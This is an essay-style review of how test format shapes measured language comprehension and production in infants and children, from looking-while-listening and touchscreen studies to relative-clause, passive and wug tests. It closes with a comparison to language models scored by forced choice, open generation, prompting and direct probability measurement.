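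The first assumption roughly matches how three-year-olds behave. The children in Pomper and Saffran's study looked at the right picture for 77 per cent of the window in the first half of the session. Applied to that figure, the know-or-guess formula for picture selection gives 54 per cent of words known, which is surely too low for three-year-olds hearing "sock" and "blue". Children who know a word still look at the other picture some of the time, so the share of time they spend looking at the right picture can't be treated as the share of words they know.

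Bergelson and Swingley write that their design does not support strong conclusions about individual words or individual children, since each infant heard each word on only three trials. A positive score also does not show that an infant knows words, because about half of a group of infants who knew no words would have one by chance.

Gerbrand, Wengman and Forssman (2025), in *Gazing Into Language Development*, tested how reliable an individual infant's score is by giving 70 Swedish infants the same kind of test at 10, 11.5 and 18 months. The group scored above chance each time. But infants who scored well at 10 months did not tend to score well seven weeks later (the correlation was −0.19, not reliably different from zero). Scores at 10 and 18 months correlated at 0.31, which Gerbrand and colleagues take as partial evidence of stability, but scores at 11.5 and 18 months were not correlated.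 At 18 months, scores began to match modestly with parents' reports of how many words their children said. Before that age, the test seems useful for studying groups of infants but poor for assessing individuals.

Weaver and Saffran found that looking depended on whether infants knew the distractor's name as well as the target's, which fits their point about ruling out the wrong picture.

There is a separate dispute about how rich this knowledge is. Bergelson and Swingley argue that their infants had learned more than a link between a sound and a familiar sight. The photographs did not show the infants' own cups and bananas, the image for each word changed each time, and no parent pronounces a word twice in exactly the same way. To succeed, an infant had to treat new examples as members of a category, which is how common nouns work. This is a good argument against pure memorisation, but it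 does not establish what the category includes, and Bergelson and Swingley concede that infants' categories may depend more on how things look than on what they are for.

An experiment by Bergelson and Aslin, described by Steil and colleagues, suggests that the boundaries of infants' word meanings may be loose. Six-month-olds who heard "mouth" looked at the mouth when the other picture was a ball, but not when it was a nose. Perhaps they knew only that "mouth" has to do with faces. In the 2012 scene trials, however, infants had to find a banana among other mealtime things, and as a group they did. But that was the weaker of the two results, and I would not base a claim about precise meanings on it.

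### "The boy is gorping the girl"

Researchers test grammar in a similar way, with two videos instead of two pictures. *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions* describes an early version in which 17-month-olds heard "Where is Cookie Monster washing Big Bird?" One video showed Cookie Monster washing Big Bird, and the other showed the reverse. Word order was the only cue to which video matched the question, and the children looked more at the matching one.

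A child could do this by knowing something about "wash" in particular, such as that the washer comes first. A made-up verb rules that out because the child has never heard it before. Donnelly and Kidd describe such a test in *On the Structure and Source of Individual Differences in Toddlers' Comprehension*. The child first meets the two characters, a boy and a girl, and has two practice trials with familiar verbs. In the test, one video shows the boy doing something unfamiliar to the girl, and the other shows the girl doing something unfamiliar to the boy. Each video plays alone for five seconds. Then both play side by side for two periods of eight seconds, and the child hears "The boy is gorping the girl" or a similar sentence five times in all. The score is the share of looking time spent on the video in which the boy acts on the girl. A second trial uses another verb, "tam", and reverses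 the roles.

Gertner and colleagues devised this version and ran four studies with 21- and 25-month-olds. In all four, the children looked at the matching video more than expected by chance, and did so within the first two seconds of the first trial. Because 21-month-olds say very few verbs, the researchers concluded that these children already had an abstract grasp of who acts on whom, independent of any particular verb.

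Dittmar and colleagues objected to the practice trials, in which the children had heard sentences such as "the boy is washing the girl" about the same two characters as in the test. The children might have learned during practice that a sentence starting with "the boy" goes with a video in which the boy acts. When they removed such sentences from the practice trials, German 21-month-olds no longer performed above chance. Scott and colleagues then found that children succeeded without any practice trials, but with different events, such as a ball jumping over a flower.

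Most of these studies had 30 children or fewer. Donnelly and Kidd tested 92 two-year-olds, using practice sentences like "Find washing!" that gave no clue about word order. The children looked at the matching video 51 per cent of the time. The data were about 30 times as probable if the children had no preference as if they had one of the size that Gertner and colleagues found. They showed no reliable preference in any part of the trials.

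The practice trials make this apparent failure to replicate harder to interpret. With verbs that two-year-olds probably know, such as "tickle" and "hug", the same children reached only 54 per cent, even after a correction for the actions they liked watching. If knowing a verb shifts looking by only four points, this version of the test was unlikely to detect weaker knowledge of word order. The result is therefore better evidence that the effect is fragile than that two-year-olds lack the grammar.

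Researchers who believe in early abstraction also think that children have categories such as subject and agent from early on, and that they fail tests because of other demands, such as having to recognise the nouns quickly enough. These researchers dismiss the common counterevidence that two-year-olds rarely use a new verb in a sentence pattern they have not heard it in. Many English verbs fit only some patterns, so the children's caution may be sensible.

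Their opponents, who hold that children build grammar gradually out of phrases they have heard, answer that choosing between two videos takes only a rudimentary grasp of word order. They point to a computer model by Chang and colleagues that needed less input to pass a simulated looking test than to produce sentences. Choosing "dog" over "cat" is likewise easier than coming up with "dog" unaided. Success at 21 months is therefore compatible with both theories, and so is failure if test demands can explain it.

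Donnelly and Kidd therefore looked at how the children differed from one another. Scores should form two groups, one at chance and one above it, if children either have the pattern or lack it, and a continuum if knowledge grows gradually. The two models fitted almost equally well. The two-group model estimated that 19 per cent of the children knew the pattern, with a range of uncertainty from 2 to 85 per cent. The scores showed little consistent difference between children, since those who did well on one trial tended to do slightly worse on the other.

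### Looking and touching in the same toddlers

Researchers can check what looking means by measuring a second response from the same child, such as touch. Hendrickson and Friend (2013), in *Quantifying the Relationship Between Infants' Haptic and Visual Response to Word-Object Pairings*, sat 49 toddlers aged 16 to 18 months in front of a touchscreen. On each of 41 trials, two images appeared, such as a cow and a pig, and an experimenter said "Where is the cow? Touch cow." Touching the cow produced a moo. The trial ended when the child touched the screen or after seven seconds, and cameras recorded the child's eyes and hands.

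In *Looking and touching*, Hendrickson (2015) reports a similar experiment that measured how quickly 16-month-olds looked at the named picture. The children's failures rank in opposite orders on the two measures.

| Child's response | Looking at the named picture (2013) | Speed of looking at it (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Touched the right picture | 64.9% | Fast |
| Touched the wrong picture | 39.0% | About as fast |
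| Touched neither | 54.7% | Slower |

Judging by the share of looking, the children knew something about the word when they didn't touch any picture, but knew nothing about it when they touched the wrong one. Hendrickson and Friend therefore suggest that touching tests can underestimate vocabulary. Hendrickson interprets the two responses the opposite way, based on the speed of looking. She concludes that a wrong touch goes with partial knowledge, and no touch with a failure to connect the word to the picture.

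Both patterns have ordinary explanations. Children look where they are about to touch, so a wrong touch lowers the share of looking at the right picture even if the child has some idea of the word. A child who has lost interest may be slow to look and not touch at all. The toddlers in Hendrickson and Friend's study shifted their gaze about a third less often on trials without a touch, which fits passive watching. Still, 54.7 per cent is well above chance for a group of this size, so it would be a mistake to score every missing touch as ignorance of the word.

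The usual explanation for such gaps between looking and reaching is that reaching makes the task harder, because the child must plan and carry out a movement. Hendrickson and Friend discuss an alternative, in which knowledge comes in degrees and a weak link between "dog" and dogs is enough to make a child look at a dog but not reach for it. They cite an experiment by Gurteen and colleagues in which infants of 13 and 17 months, just after learning a new word, looked longer at the right object but did not reach for it. Both accounts predict this result, but the first treats the gap as a nuisance to remove, while the second takes part of it to reflect how well the child knows the word.

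Later results give the second account some support. Hendrickson, Poulin-Dubois and colleagues, in *Assessing a continuum of lexical-semantic knowledge in the second year of life*, found that children at 22 months still sometimes looked quickly at the named picture but touched the other one, and that partial knowledge of a word predicted how well a child would understand it later. Difficulty with reaching would not obviously predict later understanding. Smolak, Hendrickson and colleagues, in *Visual and haptic responses as measures of word comprehension*, compared the two responses as predictors of later vocabulary. The number of words a toddler could reliably identify by touch still predicted later vocabulary when they controlled for looking speed, but looking speed did not when they controlled for the number of words. Touching may miss the words a toddler knows least well, but it appears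 to predict later vocabulary better than looking speed does.

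## Children tested on the same sentences in several formats

Toddlers sometimes look at the right picture without touching it. From about age three, children can also answer yes or no, repeat a sentence, colour in a drawing or describe a scene, so researchers can test the same sentence in several ways. Many of these experiments use relative clauses, such as "that was hiding" in "He found the girl that was hiding". The clause tells the listener which girl the speaker means.

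*Assessing Children's Understanding of Complex Syntax* (2019) compares two tests of relative clauses in 103 children aged between three and a half and nearly five. In the picture-selection test, the child chose which of four pictures matched a sentence. In the sentence-verification test, the child watched a single animation and judged whether it matched the sentence. Children scored higher on verification regardless of age. The advantage was larger for some types of clause than for others, and the order of difficulty of the types differed between the tests.

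### How much guessing explains

A child who guesses will be right half the time on verification, which has two possible answers, and a quarter of the time with four pictures. If children know 40 per cent of the sentences and guess the rest, they will score 70 per cent on verification and 55 per cent with four pictures. The gap is about the same if knowledge comes in degrees. With a d′ of 1 and no preference for yes or no, a child would score 69 per cent on verification and 55 per cent with four pictures. A difference of 15 points would therefore not show that verification makes fewer demands on children.

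Guessing could also make the advantage uneven. If children either know a sentence or guess, verification adds (1 − k)/4 to their score, where k is the share of sentences they know. That adds 5 points for a construction they know 80 per cent of the time and 20 points for one they know 20 per cent of the time. But guessing can't change the order of difficulty, because the construction children know better scores higher in both formats. The change in order is therefore more informative than the uneven advantage, and it suggests that the particular pictures or animations made some constructions harder in one test than in the other.

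Frizelle, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *The understanding of complex syntax in children with Down syndrome*, describe a later version of the verification test. The child watches an animation of about six seconds while a recorded voice says the sentence, and touches a smiley face if the two match or a sad face if they don't. Each construction has eight animations, four of which match. The animation for "He laughed at the girl he threw the ball to" shows two girls, and in the mismatching version he laughs at the one he didn't throw the ball to.

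Most children who did not understand a construction tended to touch the smiley face. A child who always does so scores four out of eight, which is no better than chance. Passing requires at least seven correct answers, which a child who guessed would get 3.5 per cent of the time.

The same study's 33 typically developing children, who were about six and a half on average, also took four relative-clause items from the TROG-2, a standard four-picture grammar test. With chance levels made equal, 79 per cent passed on the animations and 15 per cent on the pictures. Guessing can't explain a gap that large, but the two tests used similar rather than identical sentences, which may explain some of it. Two of the four picture items were of the type "The cup that is on the box is red", which the animated test did not include.

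Contrary to what Frizelle and colleagues expected, the animations mostly did not reveal understanding that picture tests miss in children with Down syndrome. Only 39 per cent of these children scored above chance, compared with all of the typically developing children, who had similar non-verbal ability. Verification also requires children to remember the sentence long enough to compare it with the animation. Across the whole sample, the number of digits children could recall accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in their scores, on top of what mental age explained, though this figure is probably inflated because the groups differed greatly in both memory and grammar.

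Even without distractors, the sentences are not easy for every child, and the test still separates older children from younger ones. Frizelle, Oliveira-Buckley and colleagues (2025), in *The Understanding of Complex Syntax in Children From 5 to 9 Years*, gave it to 600 children in Ireland and found considerable growth between the ages of five and a half and seven.

### Repeating a sentence and finding its picture

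Frizelle, O'Neill and Bishop (2017), in *Assessing understanding of relative clauses*, compared picture selection with sentence repetition, which offers no options. Thirty-three children in Cork, aged five to six and a half, heard the same 56 sentences in two sessions up to a week apart. In one session they pointed to one of four pictures, and in the other they repeated each sentence "like a parrot". Half the children did the repetition first. In scoring the repetitions, the researchers ignored slips that would not have led a child to the wrong picture, such as a change of tense.

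Half of the sentences make a single statement and half make two.

| Example | Repeated correctly | Right picture | Share known, after correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is the cake that they cut" | 94% | 82% | 0.76 |
| "The dog ate the banana that she dropped" | 89% | 63% | 0.50 |

Repetition was easier than picture selection, even though a child can point to the right picture by chance but can't repeat a nine-word sentence that way.

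Frizelle and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the distractors. For "He saw the girl that picked the flowers", all four pictures show a boy, a girl and flowers. The distractors swap who sees whom, who picks the flowers, or both. A child has to remember the sentence while checking it against four similar scenes, which nobody has to do in conversation. The single-statement sentences had easier distractors. For "This is the woman that kissed the baby", one picture showed the woman holding the baby and another showed her kissing a man. This fits the smaller gap in the first row of the table, but it also means the difference between the rows could come from the pictures as well as the grammar. Some pictures even let children answer correctly without understanding the grammar, such as "whose" in "This is the girl whose cat caught a mouse".

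One objection to repetition tests is that a child can repeat a sentence without understanding it. In a small study from 1986, which Frizelle and colleagues discuss, six four-year-olds repeated sentences that they could not match to the right pictures. Researchers who favour repetition tests reply that grammar helps children remember. In one experiment, the grammatical strings that children could repeat were over three and a half words longer than the ungrammatical ones. This is good evidence that repetition draws on knowledge of sentence structure, but a child could recognise the structure and still not work out who did what.

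The order of difficulty of the constructions was nearly the same in both tests (a correlation of 0.95), but children's scores on one test were almost unrelated to their scores on the other (0.08). One child, aged five years and four months, repeated 55 of the 56 sentences correctly but found the right picture for only 28. Some of this mismatch is unsurprising, because most children repeated nearly everything correctly, so there was little variation in the repetition scores to correlate with the picture scores.

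Frizelle and colleagues ran a simulation to see what could produce this pattern. They began with a model in which success at repetition depends only on how easy the sentence is and how good the child's grammar is:

R = P(sentence) × P(child)

For picture selection, they used the know-or-guess formula with four options:

C = R + (1 − R)/4

With values of 0.9 for the sentence and 0.7 for the child, R is 0.63 and C is 0.72. So the model predicts that children will do better with pictures, which is the opposite of what happened. The fit improved when the researchers added a skill that varies from child to child, affects only picture selection and matters more for the harder sentences. They interpret this skill as the ability to cope with the demands of the picture test. The simulation would work equally well if the skill were working out what a sentence means, since repetition may not require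 that.

If the pictures overload memory and inhibitory control, children who are better at both should make fewer mistakes. But Macdonald et al., in *The role of animacy in children's interpretation of relative clauses in English*, found that neither verbal memory nor inhibitory control predicted accuracy on relative clauses in a sentence–picture matching task. This counts against the overload explanation, at least in its simplest form. Similar pictures might still confuse children in a way that general tests of memory and inhibitory control don't detect.

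### Colouring a picture instead of choosing one

Researchers can test whether having to choose between pictures causes children's errors by combining the pictures into one. In an experiment by Adani, children saw a single picture of a horse chasing a lion that was chasing another horse, and heard "Show me the horse that the lion is chasing". They still answered by pointing, but they no longer had to compare scenes, and they did better on this type of sentence.

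Pinto and Zuckerman (2018), in *Coloring Book*, used a single uncoloured drawing instead of showing children the alternatives. On a tablet, the child sees one monkey scratching another and hears "The green monkey is scratched by the red monkey". The child touches a colour and then the monkey that should have it. A child who colours the scratching monkey red has understood the passive. In the picture-selection version, the child hears the same sentence and chooses from three coloured copies of the drawing.

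Sixty Dutch children aged roughly four to eight and a half took both versions, a week apart. The 24 sentences included passives, pronouns and verb tenses. After two exclusions, the average score was 80 per cent with the pictures and 85 per cent with colouring. The three younger age groups scored five to eight points higher with colouring, while the oldest group, already near 90 per cent, did no better. Half of the children did better with colouring, but almost a third did better with pictures.

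Guessing probably contributes little to this difference, because a child who knows the colour words but not the passive has an even chance of being right in both tasks. In colouring, the child has to guess which of two monkeys is which. In picture selection, the child can rule out any picture with the wrong colours, which also leaves an even chance. However, some of the five points may come from children changing their first choice, since in colouring, unlike in picture selection, they could see the result and revise it.

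For vocabulary, the result went the other way. Pinto and Zuckerman tested 54 children aged four to six who had recently arrived in the Netherlands and had spent an average of 199 days at a special language school. On 20 Dutch words, the children averaged 73 per cent with picture selection and 51 per cent when they had to colour the right thing in a scene after hearing a sentence such as "The tractor is blue". The chance level was 25 per cent with four pictures and 8 to 10 per cent in a scene with 10 to 12 things to colour. Correcting for guessing gives about 0.64 for picture selection and 0.46 for colouring, so blind guessing explains only a little of the gap. Children with a vague idea of a word could presumably rule out some of the four pictures, which would have helped them less in a scene with more objects.

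Pinto and Zuckerman argue that the lower colouring scores are more accurate. These scores were more closely related to how many words the children could name and how long they had been at the school. When the researchers controlled for colouring scores, the link between picture selection and time at school disappeared. This is fairly persuasive, but the colouring test also requires children to know colour words, which could produce the same pattern. To colour the tractor blue, a newcomer has to know "blue" as well as "tractor", and children learn colour words at school too. In addition, a teacher gave the picture test, while a researcher gave the colouring test.

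The options seem to have had opposite effects in the two experiments. The children in the grammar experiment mostly knew the constructions, but the wrong pictures could make them doubt their first interpretation. Many of the newcomers didn't know the words and could use the pictures to work out the answer.

### Looking and pointing with passives

English-speaking children have particular trouble with passives. They hear far more active sentences, in which the first person mentioned is usually the one who acts, so they may take "The boy is being pogged by the girl" to mean that the boy is doing something to the girl. Abbot-Smith, Chang and colleagues (2017) used made-up verbs to test whether children aged about 25 and 41 months make this mistake and then correct it.

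In the eye-tracking study, 114 children watched two videos side by side, one with the boy acting on the girl and one with the girl acting on the boy. Half of the children heard active sentences and half heard passives. At both 25 and 41 months, children began to favour the video in which the first-named character was acting before they could have processed the rest of the sentence. The 41-month-olds corrected themselves from about 1.8 seconds after the start of the second noun phrase ("the girl"), when those who heard actives began to look more at the video of the boy acting than those who heard passives did. The 25-month-olds showed this difference only in four windows, each shorter than a tenth of a second, the earliest more than three seconds after "the girl" began.

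In the pointing study, 101 other children saw much the same videos and had to touch the one that a Piglet puppet was talking about. The 41-month-olds again distinguished actives from passives, but the 25-month-olds did not. The younger children heard each sentence more often than the children in the eye-tracking study had, so a lack of repetition can't explain their failure.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that two-year-olds understand passives but can't show it by pointing. Abbot-Smith and colleagues say their looking result for 25-month-olds is not robust, and because different children took each test, nobody can check whether those who looked correctly would have pointed wrongly. Some of the youngest children clearly had trouble with pointing for reasons unrelated to grammar, though. The researchers had to exclude 16 of them for touching the same side of the screen on all six trials.

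### Speaking ahead of understanding

Comprehension usually develops before production, but word order seems to be an exception. In a 1975 study by Chapman and Miller, children under three used toys to act out sentences such as "The boat is pulling the girl". They were right only about half the time, often making the girl pull the boat. When the same children described what an experimenter did with the toys, they put the words in the right order more than 80 per cent of the time. Critics attributed the low comprehension scores to the use of toys, since a child who wants to play may not follow instructions.

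*Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions* reports an attempt to settle this with easier comprehension tests. Fifteen Dutch two-year-olds and 17 Dutch three-year-olds heard sentences with the verbs for "push" and "pull". In picture selection, they pointed to one of two animated pictures that showed the same action with the roles reversed. In preferential looking, they only had to watch the same kind of pair. In the production task, they described what was happening in one animated picture to a puppet whose eyes were closed.

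| Sentence (in translation) | Two-year-olds, right picture | Three-year-olds, right picture | Three-year-olds, right order in speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cow is pushing the dog | 40% | 73% | 93% |
| The dog is pushing the bus | 72% | 79% | 96% |
| The car is pushing the cow | 48% | 54% | 92% |
| The bus is pushing the car | 54% | 71% | 88% |

The two-year-olds were close to chance on most sentences. Only five of them said enough usable sentences to be scored, and those five averaged 81 per cent. The case for production coming first therefore rests mainly on the three-year-olds. On items where they gave a usable answer in both tasks, they used the right order 93 per cent of the time and chose the right picture 71 per cent of the time.

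If pointing had been the problem, the children should have done better when they only had to look. But on average, they never spent more than about 60 per cent of the time looking at the right picture in the three seconds after the subject of the sentence. According to the study, this is a sign of weak comprehension. But looking scores can be low even for familiar verbs, as they were for Donnelly and Kidd's two-year-olds. The study also includes the caveat that three-year-olds may find a pure looking task too dull to hold their attention. The picture-selection scores are better evidence because they don't depend on how long a child looks.

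Petra Hendriks, one of the researchers on the Dutch study, has an explanation based on Optimality Theory rather than task demands. In this theory, a grammar consists of preferences that can conflict, and the stronger one overrides the weaker. The relevant preferences here are for the subject to come before the object, and for the subject to be animate and the object inanimate. In adult Dutch and English, the word order preference is stronger. Hendriks proposes that in young children, the animacy preference is stronger at first.

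Suppose such a child hears "The car is pushing the cow". The interpretation in which the car pushes the cow follows word order but has a lifeless subject and a living object. The interpretation in which the cow pushes the car breaks word order but has a living subject and a lifeless object, so the child chooses it. Now suppose the child sees a car pushing a cow and has to describe it. The meaning is already fixed, with a lifeless thing acting on a living one, so only word order can decide between the possible sentences, and the child says the right one. The same immature grammar therefore leads the child to misunderstand the sentence but say it correctly.

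The results partly fit this theory. As predicted, children understood best when an animal pushed a vehicle. Even adults were slower to choose the right picture when the subject was a vehicle, which suggests that animacy still affects how they process sentences. But a child who always put animacy first would get "The car is pushing the cow" wrong every time, and the children were right about half the time. This could be consistent with the theory if some children had already changed their ranking or if each child wavered. The results for "The cow is pushing the dog" are harder to explain, because animacy favours neither interpretation and children should rely on word order. The two-year-olds scored 40 per cent, although with only 13 children this may be chance.

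Animacy also affected children's speech, which the theory did not predict. Details unrelated to grammar affected it too. Children used the right word order more often for pushing than for pulling, and more often when the action moved to the left. Some of their correct sentences may have come from naming whatever they noticed first, which was usually the one doing the pushing. If so, the production scores overstate how well children knew that word order carries meaning.

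### Wugs and memorised words

Critics of Chapman and Miller's conclusion also suspected that young children's correct sentences were phrases they had memorised. The best-known way to rule out memorised answers is the wug test, which the psychologist Jean Berko introduced in 1958. An adult shows the child a drawing of a small birdlike creature and calls it a wug. The adult then shows a drawing of two and starts a sentence for the child to finish: "There are two ..." A child who says "wugs" can't have heard the plural before, and so must have formed it by a rule or by analogy with other words.

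Most of Berko's children, aged about four to seven, could do this. But many who knew that the plural of "glass" is "glasses" did not turn the made-up "tass" into "tasses". They may have learned "glasses" as a whole word, the way an adult learns "oxen". Or they may have had a narrower rule than adults, one that adds a simple "s" and leaves alone any word that already sounds plural. Either way, the failure reflects a gap in the children's knowledge that their everyday speech had concealed. Such a child could meet the standard of using a form in 90 per cent of the places that require it just by talking about familiar things.

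A child who knows the plural can also fail because of the task's other demands. The child has to catch a strange word on one hearing, treat it as the name of a thing, remember it and finish someone else's sentence. A shy four-year-old might say nothing, or just say "two". Comparing "wug" with "tass" helps separate the two causes, since both words involve these demands. A child who says "wugs" but not "tasses" has understood the task, so the problem must be the ending. If a child fails on both, the cause could be either.

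Freer production avoids the strange words but gives the researcher less control. Frizelle, Thompson and colleagues (2018) asked children to tell stories and found that the types of clause they used depended on which of two similar stories they told. Researchers who ask children under five to make up a story from pictures may underestimate the grammar the children know. A child who can produce relative clauses may tell a story that doesn't need one.

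Assuming that the test with options is the less demanding one is therefore risky. A researcher who assumed this in the Cork study and subtracted the repetition score from the picture score would get a demand gap of −26 percentage points for the harder sentences. For these five-year-olds, rejecting three pictures that differed only in who does what to whom seems to have been harder than saying the sentence aloud.

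## Language models tested on the same items in several formats

The five-year-olds in Cork found it easier to repeat a sentence than to pick out its picture. Language models more often show the opposite pattern, doing better when they choose an answer than when they write one. Hu and Frank took the idea of task demands from research on children and asked whether added demands lower the scores of less capable models the most, as they seem to do for younger children.

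Hu and Frank tested 13 models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). All were base models, which are trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Hu and Frank use size as a rough stand-in for capability and don't claim that a small model resembles a young child. They measured four abilities, each in two formats.

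| Ability | Lower-demand test | Higher-demand test |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern of digits | Choose among eight answers | Write the answer |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Choose between two answers | Write the answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Probability of the word straight after the passage | Probability of the word after a prompt that asks for it |
| Recognising a grammatical sentence | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Reply "1" or "2" to a question about them |

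### Digit patterns and trick questions

The digit puzzles come from *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022). In a simple one, the first row of a grid is 3, 5, 7, the second is 1, 3, 5, and the third is 5, 7 and a blank, so the answer is 9. Each puzzle has seven distractors, some copied from elsewhere in the grid and some made by changing a digit of the right answer by 1 or 2. For the forced-choice test, Hu and Frank compared the probabilities of the eight answers. For open generation, they had the model generate text until it closed the bracket and then checked the digits.

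In one of the trick questions, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The intuitive answer for the coat's price is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. The forced-choice test compared only these two answers. In open generation, Hu and Frank read each reply and labelled it correct, intuitive or neither.

The models did better when given options, and larger models tended to have a smaller demand gap, measured in log odds. Hu and Frank used a regression with an interaction term to test whether the effect of format depended on model size. The interaction was significant for the digit puzzles (p = 0.009) but not for the trick questions.

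The trick questions are a poor example of hidden ability. Small models only slightly preferred the correct answer to the intuitive one, which is close to guessing, and they gave much more probability to odd answers that were neither. Larger models strongly preferred the intuitive answer, so the gap between their forced-choice and open-generation scores may have been smaller partly because they did worse on the forced choice.

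The evidence for a trend within families is also limited. Hu and Frank tested one Mistral model, two models each from OLMo and Gemma, three sizes of Llama-2 and five of Pythia. Pythia is the exception to the trend, as its gap stayed about the same from 1 to 12 billion parameters. Hu and Frank suggest that this is because Pythia was trained on about a tenth as much text as the others.

### How guessing can shrink the gap

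The smaller gaps of the larger models could come partly from guessing, which log odds do not correct for. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers, writes all of those correctly and gets nothing else right. If it guesses the rest when it has m options, the difference between its two scores in log odds simplifies to

gap = ln(1 + 1/((m − 1)k))

This gets smaller as k grows, even though the model has no difficulty at all with writing.

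| Answers known and written | Score with 8 options | Gap | Score with 2 options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 1.35 | 53% | 3.04 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.54 | 60% | 1.79 |
| 50% | 56% | 0.25 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 80% | 83% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.81 |

If larger models simply know more answers, they will have smaller gaps. The regression for the digit puzzles also uses log odds, so its interaction could be significant for the same reason. Guessing would affect the trick questions even more because they have only two options.

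A second analysis suggests that guessing isn't the whole explanation. Hu and Frank tested ten versions of one model, OLMo 7B, saved at different points in its training. On the digit puzzles, accuracy at first rose more slowly in open generation than in forced choice. If guessing were the only difference between the formats, accuracy would rise faster in open generation, because knowing the answers to another 8% of the puzzles would add 8 points to the open-generation score but only 7 to the forced-choice score with eight options. The result fits better with the idea that knowledge comes in degrees, so that a model can rank the right answer above seven others well before it ranks it above everything else it might write.

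Webb and colleagues had given the same puzzles to GPT-3 and to 40 students in Los Angeles, and their results show that the format can also change a comparison between a model and people. GPT-3 did better than the students in both formats, but its odds of being right were 1.9 times theirs when both wrote the answer and 6.3 times theirs when both chose from options. Guessing can't explain the larger lead, because it gives more help to whoever knows less. The procedure might explain it. The students wrote their own answer before they saw the options and may have stuck to it, whereas GPT-3's choice was based on the probabilities of the options and wasn't influenced by an earlier answer.

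### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Guessing does not distort the other two comparisons in Hu and Frank. The two grammar tests have the same chance level, and word prediction is scored by the log probability of the right word, so there are no options to guess from. The gap was again smaller in larger models, with clear evidence for word prediction (p = 0.005) and borderline evidence for grammar (p = 0.046). These results support the claim about size better than the reasoning tests do. However, the prompted grammar scores of the Pythia and OLMo models stayed close to chance at every size.

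The passages for word prediction were public before the models' training ended, so some models may have memorised them. Memorisation should help most when a model continues the passage directly, which would widen the gap between that format and prompting. But larger models tend to memorise more, so their gap should be larger, and Hu and Frank found that it was smaller. Saved versions of OLMo 7B show the same trend over training. The probability of the right word directly after the passage rose quickly and levelled off, while its probability after the prompt kept rising.

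The comparison between prompts and probabilities goes back to *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023). For example, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after the words "The keys to the cabinet", or after a prompt in which the researcher quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next. The two methods would give identical results if the model's answers about its own predictions were perfectly accurate, but nothing in its training guarantees that accuracy.

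Hu and Levy compared direct measurement of probabilities with prompting in three Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using three wordings of each prompt. In one experiment, the models predicted the last words of 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items that were too recent to have been in the training text. Another tested which of two words was more plausible, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the". The last two used minimal pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Direct measurement nearly always gave the best result. Among the exceptions, the smallest Flan-T5 model predicted last words best after an instruction, and two of the OpenAI models did relatively well on plausibility when asked a question.

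In the two grammar experiments, every model that performed above chance did better when it saw two sentences and chose the better one than when it saw a single sentence and answered whether it was good English. One likely reason is that the models tend to answer "yes", like the children who kept touching the smiley face. A model with this tendency may still be more confident about the grammatical sentences, and choosing between two sentences or comparing their probabilities makes use of that difference.

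Hu and Levy also checked whether prompts and direct measurements agreed on individual items. The correlation was weaker the less a task resembled predicting the next word, and the further the prompt separated the words in question from the point where the model had to answer. A prompt is therefore more than a noisier reading of the same quantity, and a failure on one is weak evidence that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge. For many commercial models, prompting is nevertheless the only option. OpenAI removed access to the probabilities Hu and Levy needed from one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. (There is a further dispute over whether people and models should receive the same grammaticality prompts.)

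Hu and Levy propose that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and its performance in how it responds to prompts. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for models. He argues that a person can correct a slip given more time, whereas a model always computes the same probabilities from the same text, so its errors are errors of competence. Hu and Levy answer that models can correct errors when the prompt includes examples or lets them write out their reasoning. This is a good reply to the claim that extra resources never help. But their proposal has trouble explaining the cases in which a prompt did better than direct measurement, since performance should not reveal more than competence contains. It seems safer to treat sentence probabilities as a measurement that places few demands on the model than as competence itself.

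### Why a word may be easier to understand than to say

In *Language production is harder than comprehension for children and language models*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) report that production is harder than comprehension for both text-only and vision–language models. The gap was smaller in models with more training, and larger for predicates, such as verbs, than for nouns. Children show the same two patterns, which raises the question of whether the gap has the same source in children and models.

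The usual explanations for why children understand more than they say are that speaking requires control of the mouth and tongue, or that it depends on wanting to communicate. Hu and colleagues propose that the structure of the two tasks is enough to explain the gap. A speaker has to pick one particular word, while a listener usually picks a response from the few that the situation allows.

An earlier thesis on language learning, *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, offers a way to make this precise. It treats a language as a joint probability distribution over pairs of sentences and meanings. Comprehension looks for a likely meaning given the words, and production looks for likely words given the meaning. The same distribution can then make one easy and the other hard. Take 200 imagined occasions, half about dogs and half about cats:

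| Meaning | "doggie" | "puppy" | "dog" | "kitty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 99 |

A child who had learned exactly these proportions would take the word "dog" to mean a dog 91 per cent of the time (10/11), but would say "dog" only 10 per cent of the time when shown one. This may also be why the gap is larger for predicates. A picture of a dog in a park leaves few choices of noun, but "running", "playing" and "chasing" might all describe what the dog is doing.

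A language model has no mouth and no wish to communicate, so neither can explain why it produces fewer words than it understands. This is good evidence that such a gap can arise without them, but they may still contribute to the gap in children. Finding out would require comparing the sizes of the gaps. Suppose a child and a model both understood 80 per cent of a set of words, but the model produced 50 per cent of them and the child only 30. The child's gap would be 20 points larger, and pronunciation, shyness and other causes could account for the difference. This comparison would assume that the model's knowledge was organised like the child's. For a text-only model, which cannot be tested with pictures, the result would also depend on what the researcher counts as comprehension.

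The structural account has more trouble explaining cases where children's production comes before their comprehension, as it seemed to for Dutch word order. English plurals may be another case. *Children's expressive and receptive knowledge of the English regular plural* (Meylan, Levy and Bergelson, 2025) describes some studies in which children formed plurals of new words before the age of two, and others in which their understanding of the plural was limited or variable up to the age of three. If only the number of alternatives matters, choosing between a picture of one thing and a picture of several should be easy. Perhaps children miss the final "s", or have learned to rely on other words, such as "two", to tell how many things there are, but both explanations involve more than the structure of the task.

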